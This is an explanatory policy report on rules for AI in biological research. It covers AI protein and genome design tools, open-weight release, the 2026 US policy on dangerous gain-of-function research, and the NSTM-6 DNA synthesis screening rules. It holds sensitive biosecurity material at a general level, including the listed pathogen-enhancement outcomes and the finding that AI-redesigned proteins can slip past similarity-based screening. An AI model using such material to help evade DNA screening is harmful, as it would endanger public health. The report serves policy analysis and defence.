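# Rules for AI in biological research: the instruments, whom they bind and what they leave uncovered

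## AI tools in biology and the points at which rules can act

Scientists now use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict the shapes of proteins, design molecules and DNA sequences, plan experiments and, in some laboratories, direct the robots that carry them out. Most of this work aims at medicines, vaccines and basic knowledge. Some of it is dual-use research, which has a legitimate purpose but could produce results that help someone cause harm. Governments, funders, companies and groups of scientists have written rules for dual-use research, but the older rules are poorly suited to AI tools. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu and colleagues (2025) note that expert advice on dangerous research has historically focused on laboratory work, and that AI developers have no common way of checking biological models for risk.

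The rules guard against the deliberate misuse of biology (biosecurity) and against accidents (biosafety). *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman, 2026), published by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, says that AI policy has mostly concerned deliberate misuse. It predicts that AI will bring more people into advanced biology, including hobbyists and people in poorly equipped laboratories who mean no harm but work at the edge of normal safety procedures. Laboratory accidents are frequent and usually minor, while deliberate attacks are rarer and potentially far worse. Many measures help with both. For example, limiting who may handle a dangerous material makes theft harder and also keeps untrained people from handling it. But the overlap is partial, since checking a customer's intentions does not prevent accidents when a well-meaning customer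 has poor containment.

### Two classes of AI system

A general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT, is an AI model, usually a language model, that does many kinds of task and was not built for biology. A student whose gene-editing experiment has failed can describe the experiment in ordinary English and ask it what probably went wrong.

An AI-enabled biological tool is machine-learning software trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, sequences or organisms. The best-known example is AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its developers trained it on laboratory measurements of the structures of about 200,000 proteins. The largest tools, called biological foundation models, learn from broad sequence data and can be adapted to many tasks. One example is Evo 2, a model of genomes.

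Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, separated the two classes because they change risk in different ways. A language model can explain, translate and troubleshoot, which gives beginners help they would otherwise need from an experienced colleague. Experts already have such colleagues, so they gain mainly speed. General-purpose models may therefore increase the number of people able to do advanced work. Protein design software is of little use to someone who cannot prepare the input or judge the output, but it can give a specialist designs that nobody would produce by hand. Sandbrink writes that such tools "expand the capabilities of sophisticated actors", as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

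AI agents now connect the two classes. An agent is a general-purpose model with added planning, memory and the ability to operate other software. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, cites an assessment by the research institute RAND in which agents could already choose among several biological tools and carry out the first steps of running them. CRISPR-GPT, a system of language-model agents for gene editing, has helped junior researchers plan successful experiments. If an agent can run specialist software, beginners no longer need the expertise to run it themselves, and a rule based on assessing each system separately can miss what the two can do together.

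The classes also differ in which safeguards suit them. Developers can train a chatbot to decline a harmful request. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that this method transfers poorly to models of proteins and genomes, whose inputs and outputs are mostly sequences and structures. These models receive no sentence that reveals the user's purpose. Most of the protection for biological tools therefore has to come from outside the model.

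### What current tools can and cannot design

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) is the main reference on what biological AI tools can do. It is the consensus report of an expert committee convened by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The committee examined what AI adds at each stage of the cycle bioengineers repeat: designing something, building it, testing it and learning from the result. It found the largest gain in ideas and design. The committee did not cover chatbots, use classified information or attempt a threat assessment.

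The size of that gain depends on how complex the design is. The committee judged that existing tools could design simple biomolecules, including toxins, though the harm from these would probably stay local. It found that tools might model a few specific features involved in making an existing pathogen more virulent, but that poor data and the complex interactions between pathogen and host limited the results. It found no tool that could design a virus from scratch, and no known dataset that could train such a tool.

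Differences in the available data explain much of this pattern. AlphaFold predicts protein structures, which scientists have measured for decades. The behaviour of a virus is much harder to measure. The National Academies committee noted that a public repository held more than 15 million sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19, but researchers had measured how the variants behave for only a small fraction of them. The data is comparatively good for the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into cells, but engineers still had to generate large libraries of candidates and narrow them down through repeated rounds of building and testing.

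In their 2026 review *From capability uplift to capability governance*, Luhachack, Connell and Berger, of the National Academies and Rutgers University, report that AI agents, genome-scale models and self-driving laboratories have gone from prospects to early demonstrations. In one demonstration, the Virtual Lab, a team of AI agents designed small antibody fragments against the COVID-19 virus while a human gave only high-level feedback. Luhachack and colleagues still describe building and testing as a bottleneck, and they caution that Evo 2's abilities do not amount to being able to design dangerous new pathogens.

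The review by Chan and colleagues reports that researchers have used Evo and Evo 2 to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the resulting phages were viable in the laboratory. The committee's finding that no tool can design a virus therefore needs a qualification, but only a small one, because the researchers started from a small, well-studied phage and later work found that Evo 2's viable designs stayed close to known sequences. No published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen that experiments then confirmed. Most of this science appears in the open literature, but unpublished work cannot be ruled out.

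A design produced on a computer is a prediction, and someone has to make the molecule or organism and test it to learn whether it does anything. The National Academies committee stressed that AI design tools do not necessarily make this physical work easier. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, summarizes the early trials with human participants as showing that AI does not yet help novices much with laboratory work but helps substantially with computational biology.

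### The path from data to organism

A biological design passes through several hands before it becomes a living thing, and a rule can apply at each handover.

The first point at which rules can act is training data. The National Academies committee treats the appearance of a new dataset as the leading indicator of a new capability. It therefore recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which officials test what models can do with a certain kind of data if it becomes available. A rule can restrict who obtains a sensitive dataset, or a developer can leave it out of training, as Evo 2's developers did with viruses known to infect humans. The committee also urged US agencies to build large public datasets for AI, because a lack of data limits useful tools as well as dangerous ones.

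During training, a rule can address only the developer. Lawmakers can ask for notice, documentation or safety tests, but they need a measurable trigger. Several laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Compute is easy to count but is a rough guide to biological risk, since a specialised tool can need far less of it than a chatbot.

The release of weights, the trained parameters that make a model work, matters more than any other step in the digital half of the path. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Chan and colleagues argue that developers then lose the ability to monitor users, withdraw access or screen outputs, because all three depend on the developer still running the model. Many biological tools have already been released openly. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools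 in 76 countries and examined 57 leading ones closely; 82.5 per cent of the 57 had at least one open-source component. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives figures that appear to come from the same survey: 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source. If the base is 57, that is about eight tools out of thirteen, a small sample on which to base policy. A separate study of 375 biological tools found safeguards of any kind in only 3 per cent.

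When a developer keeps a model's weights private, rules can act on users' access to the model. Every request passes through the developer's computers, so a rule can require identity checks and records, and the developer can cut off a user who breaks the terms. Managed access goes further by giving a tool or dataset only to people who pass checks, with stricter checks for riskier items. Google DeepMind limits AlphaProteo, which designs proteins that bind to a chosen target, to selected researchers. GovAI proposes that access to the riskiest models should also depend on proof of good biosafety practice.

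Publication spreads methods, data and code as well as findings. Journals, funders and employers can each ask for a review before a paper appears, but they have to decide what to look for. The National Academies committee observed that basic research advances in small increments, so it is very hard to say beforehand what information deserves protection. In October 2024 a White House memorandum asked agencies to bring universities and publishers together to write voluntary standards for publishing computational models in biology.

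Ordering DNA is the step that turns a design into physical material. Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies, and synthesis screening means checking both the order and the customer before the company makes the DNA. A rule at this point applies whatever software produced the design. However, a benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, so the check has to be built into the machine or carried out when the machine is sold.

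Laboratory work has the oldest rules, which cover containment, training, permits and review by local committees. Automation is changing what these rules have to cover. In 2025 the National Academies committee found that most automated facilities served a single purpose and still needed much human labour and money. For laboratories that AI can direct, Luhachack and colleagues suggest requiring human approval before an agent orders materials or controls instruments, and limiting which procedures the machines will run. They would scale these controls to the work, since improving the yield of a harmless enzyme needs less supervision than open-ended experiments on a pathogen.

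### Kinds of instrument

The same duty, such as screening DNA orders, can appear in a statute or in a company's promise. The consequences of ignoring it will differ, even if the wording is the same.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Everyone who falls within its terms | Regulators and courts can impose penalties |
| Funding condition | Those who accept the money | The funder can withhold or withdraw support |
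| Guidance | Nobody, taken alone | A law, grant or contract that requires people to follow it |
| Company commitment | The company that makes it | The company's own decisions and reputation, unless a law backs the promise |
| Professional code | Those who sign it | The opinion of colleagues, or adoption by employers and journals |
| Treaty | The states that join it | Pressure from other states; it usually reaches a laboratory through national law |

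The United States relies heavily on the softer kinds of rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes a mixture of federal law, guidance and self-governance in biosafety and biosecurity. It finds no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties beyond the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain dangerous agents and toxins. Nor has Congress given any agency broad authority over AI. Much of the federal government's influence on research therefore comes from the conditions on its grants, which a privately funded company can avoid by declining the money.

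An instrument can gain force without a change to its text. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, wrote a common protocol for screening orders and customers, and requirements for federally funded research have since adopted that kind of screening. An executive policy can also lose force, because a president can replace it without a vote in Congress. In July 2026, the White House replaced its 2024 policy on high-risk life sciences research with a new one, in response to an executive order that called for revising or replacing it.

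### Four questions for every rule

To compare instruments as different as a grant condition and a treaty, it helps to put the same questions to each.

A rule may bind the developer of a model, the scientist who uses it, the university that employs the scientist, the company that sells the DNA, or a national government. Gaps often arise because a project involves several of these parties and the rule applies to only one.

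The trigger for a duty may be a listed pathogen, an amount of training compute, an intended experiment, a purchase or the acceptance of a grant. Each misses some cases. A list covers only what its drafters already knew about, and a trigger that depends on predicting a result is hard to apply when nobody knows what the research will produce.

A breach can lead to prosecution, a fine, loss of funding, loss of access to a tool, or embarrassment. It also matters whether anyone can detect the breach.

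A rule may exempt publication and the release of open weights, require a review beforehand, or not mention them, in which case its effect on them depends on the wording of its other terms. Published results and released weights cannot be recalled, but sharing them is also an ordinary part of good science because it lets other researchers check and extend the work.

The Federal Select Agent Program imposes duties on those who possess, use or transfer the agents and toxins on its list, and a breach can bring legal penalties. The list names physical materials, so a scientist does not come under the programme by downloading an open-weight model or publishing a sequence that the model has designed.

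## The US policy on high-risk life sciences research

The Federal Select Agent Program applies regardless of who funds the work, but it covers only the agents and toxins on its list. For other risky experiments, the US government relies mostly on funding conditions. It rewrote those conditions in July 2026, and the new text treats designing an organism on a computer very differently from making one.

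### The 2024 policy and Executive Order 14292

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) set the previous conditions, merging three older documents from 2012, 2014 and 2017. It sorted risky work into two categories. Category 1 was dual-use research of concern, whose results someone could use to cause serious harm with little or no modification. Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, including new ones that researchers might create from organisms that had posed no such threat. Projects in either category needed oversight from both the research institution and the funding agency.

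The policy addressed computational research in a section on work outside its scope, under a heading for voluntary guidance. A university could choose to assess the risks of a new biological model, but its grants did not depend on doing so. A National Academies workshop addressed this gap in April 2025. Its organizers argued that policies focused on physical laboratories did little to help people weigh the risks and benefits of information from computational studies. The National Academies also noted that some computational research might fall within the two regulated categories anyway, so computational biologists could not be sure which work the policy covered.

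The 2024 policy's effective date was 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to revise or replace the policy. In the meantime, it suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. The executive order also dealt with the screening of DNA orders.

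The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, began carrying out the order within days. Its May 2025 notice, *Implementation Update*, listed the outcomes that would make research suspect, among them the re-creation of an extinct agent or toxin. A second notice followed in June. According to the University of Maine, which quotes it, NIH would terminate support for such work by foreign entities in countries of concern or in countries without adequate oversight, and suspend support for all other such work. The suspension also covered unfunded collaborations. Grantees had 13 days to report any affected work that NIH had not already identified, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

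The U.S. Government published the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 28 July 2026, though the document is dated 20 July. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy prohibits federal funding for this research but does not make the research a crime.

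### What counts as dangerous gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Biologists do this all the time, for instance when they engineer yeast to produce a drug. The U.S. Government policy bars only work with a biological agent that meets two conditions. The work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one listed outcome, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The listed outcomes are:

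- making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that known life uses);
- weakening a useful immune response or the protection that a vaccine gives;
- making the agent resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect;
- increasing its stability, its transmissibility or the ease of spreading it;
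- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible;
- re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Societal consequences can mean damage to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. The policy's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system and a loss of trade in a farm commodity. They can also include an information hazard, which is knowledge that could itself lead to harm. Reviewers should weigh these consequences against any contribution the work would make to vaccines and other countermeasures.

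The policy defines "biological agent" broadly, as any microorganism or infectious material, natural or engineered, that can harm a living organism. Read literally, this includes the bacteriophages that researchers generated with Evo, because phages kill bacteria, and changing which bacteria a phage infects counts as a change of host. Such a project would normally pass because it threatens neither public health nor the economy. Whether a project passes therefore depends mostly on the test of societal consequences, which someone has to forecast.

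The policy is deliberately broad. It replaces a system built largely on lists with one based on risk, which suits AI-designed biology in one respect, because a newly designed organism would not be on any list. But SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will complicate decisions about what the government will support. RAND's working paper *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), published in September, recommends that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria that both experts and AI systems could apply. By contrast, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, welcomes case-by-case review of grey areas because he thinks no set of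 lists could anticipate everything that research will produce.

Work in those grey areas is called "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. It could produce a listed outcome and could have serious consequences, but it may receive federal money if reviewers conclude that it does not meet the full definition. A project is ineligible if it carries a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, and has "potential" if experts would generally expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. The policy attaches no percentage to either phrase, so two competent committees could classify the same experiment differently.

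### How a proposal moves through review

Review begins with the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project. Before applying for federal funds, the investigator must decide whether the work meets either definition and attest to that decision in writing. If the work may meet one, the investigator takes the proposal to an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. The investigator and the committee write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. A designated official at the institution then certifies that the application is accurate and truthful.

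The funding agency checks the attestations and looks for risky work that applicants have failed to identify. If it is considering a project that may be dangerous gain-of-function research, it asks for a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The plan must include any changes needed to keep the experiment outside the prohibited category. It can also include cybersecurity measures, limits on who may enter the laboratory, and notice to a journal before researchers submit a paper.

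The agency sends these documents to the independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole government. Its members are to cover fields including microbiology, clinical medicine, ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement. The funding agencies set up the panel and government officials sit on it, so it is not fully independent. The panel should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 days in an expedited review for a declared emergency or a national security need. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, notes that the funding agency still makes the final decision.

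After the award, the institutional committee checks at least once a year that the investigator is following the plan. If a project that nobody had flagged develops the potential for a listed outcome, the investigator should halt it, analyse the risk and inform the agency. If the work may have crossed into the prohibited category, the investigator must stop immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours.

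### Deadlines and penalties

Most of this system did not exist when the policy appeared. Counting from 20 July 2026, the deadlines fall as follows.

| Deadline | What is due | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 (90 days) | The single government-wide review body | Funding agencies and relevant departments |
| 17 November 2026 (120 days) | Guidance for research institutions; lists of entities of concern | Funding agencies for the guidance; intelligence, foreign affairs, health and agriculture officials for the lists |
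| 16 January 2027 (180 days) | Institutional committees, designated officials and annual training; compliance terms in every award | Research institutions for their own arrangements; agencies for the award terms |

The policy contradicts itself in two places. Its opening section gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, but a later section gives them 120, as does NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The CITI Program found a similar mismatch in the requirements for institutional committees. One passage requires a committee only at institutions that propose or support potentially dangerous federally funded research, while another requires one at every institution that receives any federal life sciences money. A small college that receives such money but does no pathogen work would have to recruit a five-member expert committee under the second passage but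 not the first.

Two surveys from mid-November do not confirm that the review body or the guidance exists. The Congressional Research Service updated its briefing on the policy on 16 November, a month after the deadline for the review body, but did not mention that anyone had set the body up. A newsletter from the law firm Jones Day (2026), dated 17 November, describes the policy but no agency guidance. Neither document is a register of agency notices, so these omissions do not prove that the government missed its deadlines. If either the guidance or the review body is missing, work that the policy might allow remains paused along with work that it forbids, because NIH will not process projects flagged as potential dangerous gain-of-function research until both are in place. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports concern among infectious disease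 specialists that limits on carefully regulated research could weaken preparation for outbreaks, and a long pause would add to that risk.

An investigator or institution that breaks the rules can immediately lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Agencies may also treat a researcher's violation as a violation by the employer. These penalties are discretionary. Under the False Claims Act, the government can also recover up to three times what it lost through a false claim for payment. Every award must state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, which makes it easier to sue under the Act when an institution has certified falsely. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, lists this liability among the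 main risks for institutions.

Detection is less certain. The review body may audit up to 25 per cent of negative attestations (statements that a project raises no concern) each year, but the policy sets no minimum. Every applicant for life sciences funding has to make an attestation, so even a modest audit rate would involve a great deal of reading.

### The rule for computational research

The U.S. Government policy covers computational work in a separate paragraph. The policy applies when a proposal "includes plans to create or modify a biological agent" that results from in silico research and the planned work would meet the definition of dangerous or potential dangerous gain-of-function research. Purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". The policy explicitly includes in this category the development of models and software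 and their use to design novel biological agents.

Computational research is not prohibited, but it is not entirely exempt from the policy. The policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics, and institutions must evaluate all their life sciences research against its categories. A computational biologist who applies for federal money therefore still has to consider whether the work falls into one of them and sign an attestation. It usually will not, because dangerous gain-of-function research is research with a biological agent, and a computer file is not a biological agent.

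The exception for entities of concern covers research in a country of concern, and research outside the United States by a listed institution or individual. The government was due to draw up the lists by 17 November. *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) reports that the 2024 policy barred funding for its two categories of risky research in North Korea, Iran, Russia, China, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela, which suggests what the new lists might contain. The new ban extends to all life sciences research. For software, the strictest rule concerns who does the work and where. If China is on the list, a US agency cannot fund a model of crop growth that a laboratory in China develops, but it can fund a model that designs viral genomes if the developers work in the United States.

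The policy also commits OSTP to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments that combine AI and biology, but it gives the group no power to review, delay or refuse a project. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) overstates the group's role by describing it as a new oversight body.

Two hypothetical grant proposals show where the line falls. In the first, a university team asks NIH for money to train a biological foundation model on many viral sequences. The team wants the model to predict which changes would let an animal virus infect new hosts, and it will post the weights online. Because nobody will handle a virus, the investigator attests that the project involves no biological agent, and the proposal goes through ordinary scientific review. No institutional committee has to review the plan to release the weights, and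 the government-wide panel never sees it.

In the second, a small laboratory wants to use an existing open-weight tool to suggest a few altered versions of a livestock virus, then make them under containment to test whether the current vaccine would still protect animals. The computing takes an afternoon and the team will release no software. But the proposal includes a plan to modify a biological agent, the work could produce a virus that the vaccine no longer stops, and an escape could damage farming and trade. The project therefore needs the initial analysis, the full assessment, the risk plan and the national panel's recommendation. If the panel sees a substantial risk of a vaccine-resistant virus, the laboratory will have to redesign the experiment or give up federal support.

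If the first team later decided to build one of its model's designs, it would have to tell the agency that its aims had changed and go through the same review. If a different laboratory built the design, that laboratory would have the duty instead, but only if the policy covered it.

### Whether making an organism is the right trigger

The Congressional Research Service cautions that AI-generated designs may not be viable and may pose no biosafety or biosecurity risk. A sequence stored on a computer cannot infect anyone, so a rule that begins with physical work applies at the point where the danger becomes real.

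The line is also easy to use, because investigators know whether a proposal includes making an organism. A rule that required them to predict what strangers might do with a piece of software would be much harder to follow, and it would affect every group that trains a protein model, nearly all of which work on medicine or basic biology. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary page from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), states that the government does not intend to impede researchers in conducting or publishing basic and applied research. The definition already causes so much trouble for laboratory experiments that extending it to software would probably produce many defensive attestations and little extra safety.

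The objection is that a design or a model can cause harm before anyone proposes to make anything. The team in the first example may publish its model's weights two years before another group uses them. By then the federal government has paid for the capability, and nobody has had to consider whether releasing it was wise. The policy is inconsistent on this point. It counts information hazards among the consequences that make research dangerous and directs investigators to consider informational risks, but those provisions have little effect on a project whose only product is information. Institutions have also lost the 2024 policy's voluntary guidance on computational work, and the new policy contains no replacement, although agencies could provide their own.

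Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey, in a *Nature* article that Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* summarizes, propose that dual-use policies reflect the risks of AI while acknowledging the benefits of genetically modifying viruses. Participants in the National Academies workshop considered a graduated approach, in which researchers' obligations would depend on the level of concern their in silico research raises. At the workshop, Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described how the laboratory conducts safety, security and dual-use reviews of work that combines computational design with experiments, such as a project to design antibodies. Such reviews are therefore feasible, at least for a national security laboratory with specialist staff.

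The physical trigger is a sound rule for most computational biology. It is weakest for the public release of models built to predict properties on the policy's list, such as transmissibility or host range, because release cannot be reversed and the eventual user may have no connection to a federal grant. This matters less while the models remain as limited as they are now. Reviewing only these models before release would cover much of the gap without involving everyone who writes biological software. Officials would have to define which models qualify, and the government has not yet settled the equivalent question for laboratory experiments.

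### Work without federal money

Funding conditions do not bind companies that take no federal money, and a footnote to the U.S. Government policy states that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would require further action through legislation. Executive Order 14292 called for work on privately funded research, and an interagency group is to explore regulations and legislation. The Washington Examiner reports that Senator Rand Paul has repeatedly introduced bills to require independent oversight of such research.

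The policy only partly covers privately funded work at a university that also receives federal life sciences money. The university must have a way to identify dangerous and potential dangerous gain-of-function research that other sponsors pay for, and must report it every year to its main federal life sciences funder. The agency treats the report as confidential business information where appropriate, and includes information about such work in its own annual report to the White House. The policy strongly encourages the university to prevent and stop dangerous projects but does not require it to. A foundation could therefore pay for an experiment on the same campus that NIH may not fund, and the policy would require the university to report it but not to stop it. Purely computational projects would not normally appear in these reports, because they involve no biological agent.

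The policy encourages, but does not require, institutions with no federal funding to adopt equivalent procedures, and warns that failing to do so may count against them if they later seek federal grants or contracts. This gives a start-up that hopes for government business some reason to comply, but very little to a company with ample private capital. If such a company makes an AI-designed organism that matches nothing on the Select Agent list, the work could fall outside both the Select Agent programme and the policy.

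## The US policy on DNA synthesis orders

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), which sets checks on orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. A rule about DNA orders can reach work that the July policy does not cover, because even a company that takes no federal money and makes an organism that is not on any government list has to obtain DNA. But NSTM-6, like the July policy, is a funding condition, so it will affect such a company only if suppliers choose to screen all their customers.

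### From industry practice to a funding condition

Suppliers began screening DNA orders before any government asked them to. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to the early 2000s, when one of the first companies to screen began comparing orders with the genomes of dangerous pathogens. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a short piece of smallpox DNA under an invented company name, which showed how little some suppliers checked.

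Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common protocol. Members compare every order with a database of regulated pathogens and with public collections of known sequences. If the software finds a worrying match, a human expert accepts the order, asks for more checks on the customer or refuses it. Members also check customers' names against government lists and keep records for eight years. Expert review is expensive, and its cost becomes a larger share of an order's price as DNA gets cheaper. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed an automatic check against a preselected list instead, but withdrew the idea within months after critics called it less effective.

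The US health department (HHS) issued its first guidance for DNA suppliers in 2010. It was voluntary, even for researchers with federal grants. A 2015 report by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that suppliers widely complied anyway. But Gammack, who heads a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening orders costs money, delays them and sometimes means turning away a sale, so a competitor that skips it can win the business.

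In 2006, a federal advisory board suggested that the government tie research grants to the use of suppliers that screen orders. The White House adopted the idea in April 2024, in its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. Researchers with federal life sciences funding could buy synthetic DNA, or machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. Cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, counted as suppliers if they distributed synthetic DNA, according to OSTP. Suppliers attested to their own compliance. They had to state that they screened customers and sequences, reported suspicious orders to the FBI, kept records and maintained basic information security, according to a forum post, *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*.

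The framework had two stages, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. From 26 April 2025, suppliers were to screen sequences of 200 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) against lists of regulated agents. From 13 October 2026, they were to screen sequences as short as 50 nucleotides and look for any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if it came from an unregulated organism.

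Nine days after the first date, Executive Order 14292 required OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan highlighted screening as a critical safeguard as AI changes the risks, according to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The order's deadline still passed in August 2025 with no new text.

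Suppliers then spent more than a year unsure which rules applied. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) note in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that the framework's standing was already in question because President Trump had withdrawn the Biden order it rested on. Epstein and colleagues treat Executive Order 14292 as having cancelled the requirements. Yet Ram (2026) was still warning on 2 October 2026, in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, that suppliers faced the second stage within days without the guidance officials had promised. NSTM-6 appeared about three weeks after the second stage was due to begin.

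### How an order passes through the checks

Under the new system, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, will write the standards for screening orders and verifying customers. It will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. This account comes from *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit that has promoted DNA screening since at least 2020.

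NIST will then test screeners, the software or services that check a sequence. To become a certified "Adherent Supplier", a supplier must use a screener that NIST has verified and meet the policy's other conditions. Anyone who receives federal life sciences money, directly or through another institution, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesizers, only from these suppliers.

Suppose a university team with a federal grant uses an AI tool to design an enzyme that breaks down plastic, and orders a gene of 900 nucleotides. The supplier verifies the customer and runs the sequence through the screener, as it must for every order of 50 nucleotides or more. If the screener finds nothing, the supplier makes the DNA and keeps its records for at least eight years. Epstein and colleagues explain that the 2010 guidance set the period at eight years because prosecutors have that long to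 bring charges under the federal law against possessing biological agents without a peaceful purpose.

When a vaccine laboratory orders a gene from a regulated virus, the screener flags the order and the supplier looks into who wants the gene and why. The 2024 framework asked suppliers to report suspicious orders. NTI reports that under NSTM-6 the screener will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while the supplier reports any concern it cannot resolve. If screeners have to report every flagged order, the authorities will receive a lot of information about ordinary vaccine research. NIST has not yet standardized the procedures, which will have to protect customers' commercial secrets as well as catch the rare dangerous order.

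According to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, HHS guidance already recommended that manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers verify their customers and identify sequences of concern before synthesis. NSTM-6 makes this a condition of certification. The machine must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorized, and it may work offline only to a limited extent and under conditions that NIST has verified.

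The government will phase in these requirements over 340 days, ending in October 2027. The timetable leaves little room for delay because each step depends on the one before it. NIST must write the standards before it can verify screeners, suppliers need verified screeners to qualify for certification, and researchers need certified suppliers to buy from.

The penalties resemble those in the July policy, including loss of federal funding and liability under the False Claims Act. They depend on a buyer's relationship with the government, so a supplier with no federal business has much less to lose.

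| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a supplier screens | The supplier's own attestation | Certification, with NIST testing both suppliers and screeners |
| Shortest sequence to screen | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| What counts as a sequence of concern | Sequences from regulated agents, then any known contributor to disease or toxicity | Whatever NIST's list and algorithm identify |
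| Benchtop synthesizers | Conditions on their sale | Conditions on their sale, and a lock on jobs that no verified screener has authorized |
| Who reports suspicious orders | Suppliers | Suppliers and screeners |

The Congressional Research Service notes that NSTM-6 makes suppliers and their customers responsible for compliance, and not necessarily the developers of biological design tools or AI models. The duty begins with a purchase, so a developer can release a model's weights, a scientist can publish a designed sequence, and a university team can train a model on viral genomes without triggering it. A laboratory that wants to build altered versions of a livestock virus, however, has to buy the DNA from a certified supplier.

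### Why AI design strains the older method

Most screening assesses an ordered sequence by its similarity to known sequences. Under the 2010 guidance, a supplier looked for the closest match in a public database and investigated if that match belonged to a regulated pathogen or toxin. If a harmless organism matched equally well, the supplier did not need to follow up. This reduced false alarms, because dangerous bacteria share many genes with harmless relatives.

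This screening method relies on dangerous sequences resembling known ones. AI design tools weaken that assumption because they can produce proteins that function like natural ones but have different sequences. That ability is valuable to drug developers, who want proteins not found in nature. NIST has warned that current screening tools might not detect some sequences of concern designed with AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. In October 2025, a Microsoft-led study in *Science* reported that screening software could miss some AI-redesigned proteins, and screening companies issued fixes before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

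Screening by function assesses what a sequence would do. The second stage of the 2024 framework moved in this direction. Ram describes its aim as catching sequences with dangerous effects, whether or not they resemble an entry on a government list. Mehta and Hopkins want official standards to measure what a screening tool can detect, because a rule that only requires comparison with a fixed list may soon be out of date. They report encouraging results from benchmarks that NIST has been developing for several years.

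But a benchmark can only measure how well a tool finds sequences of concern after someone has decided which sequences count, and experts have disagreed about that for two decades.

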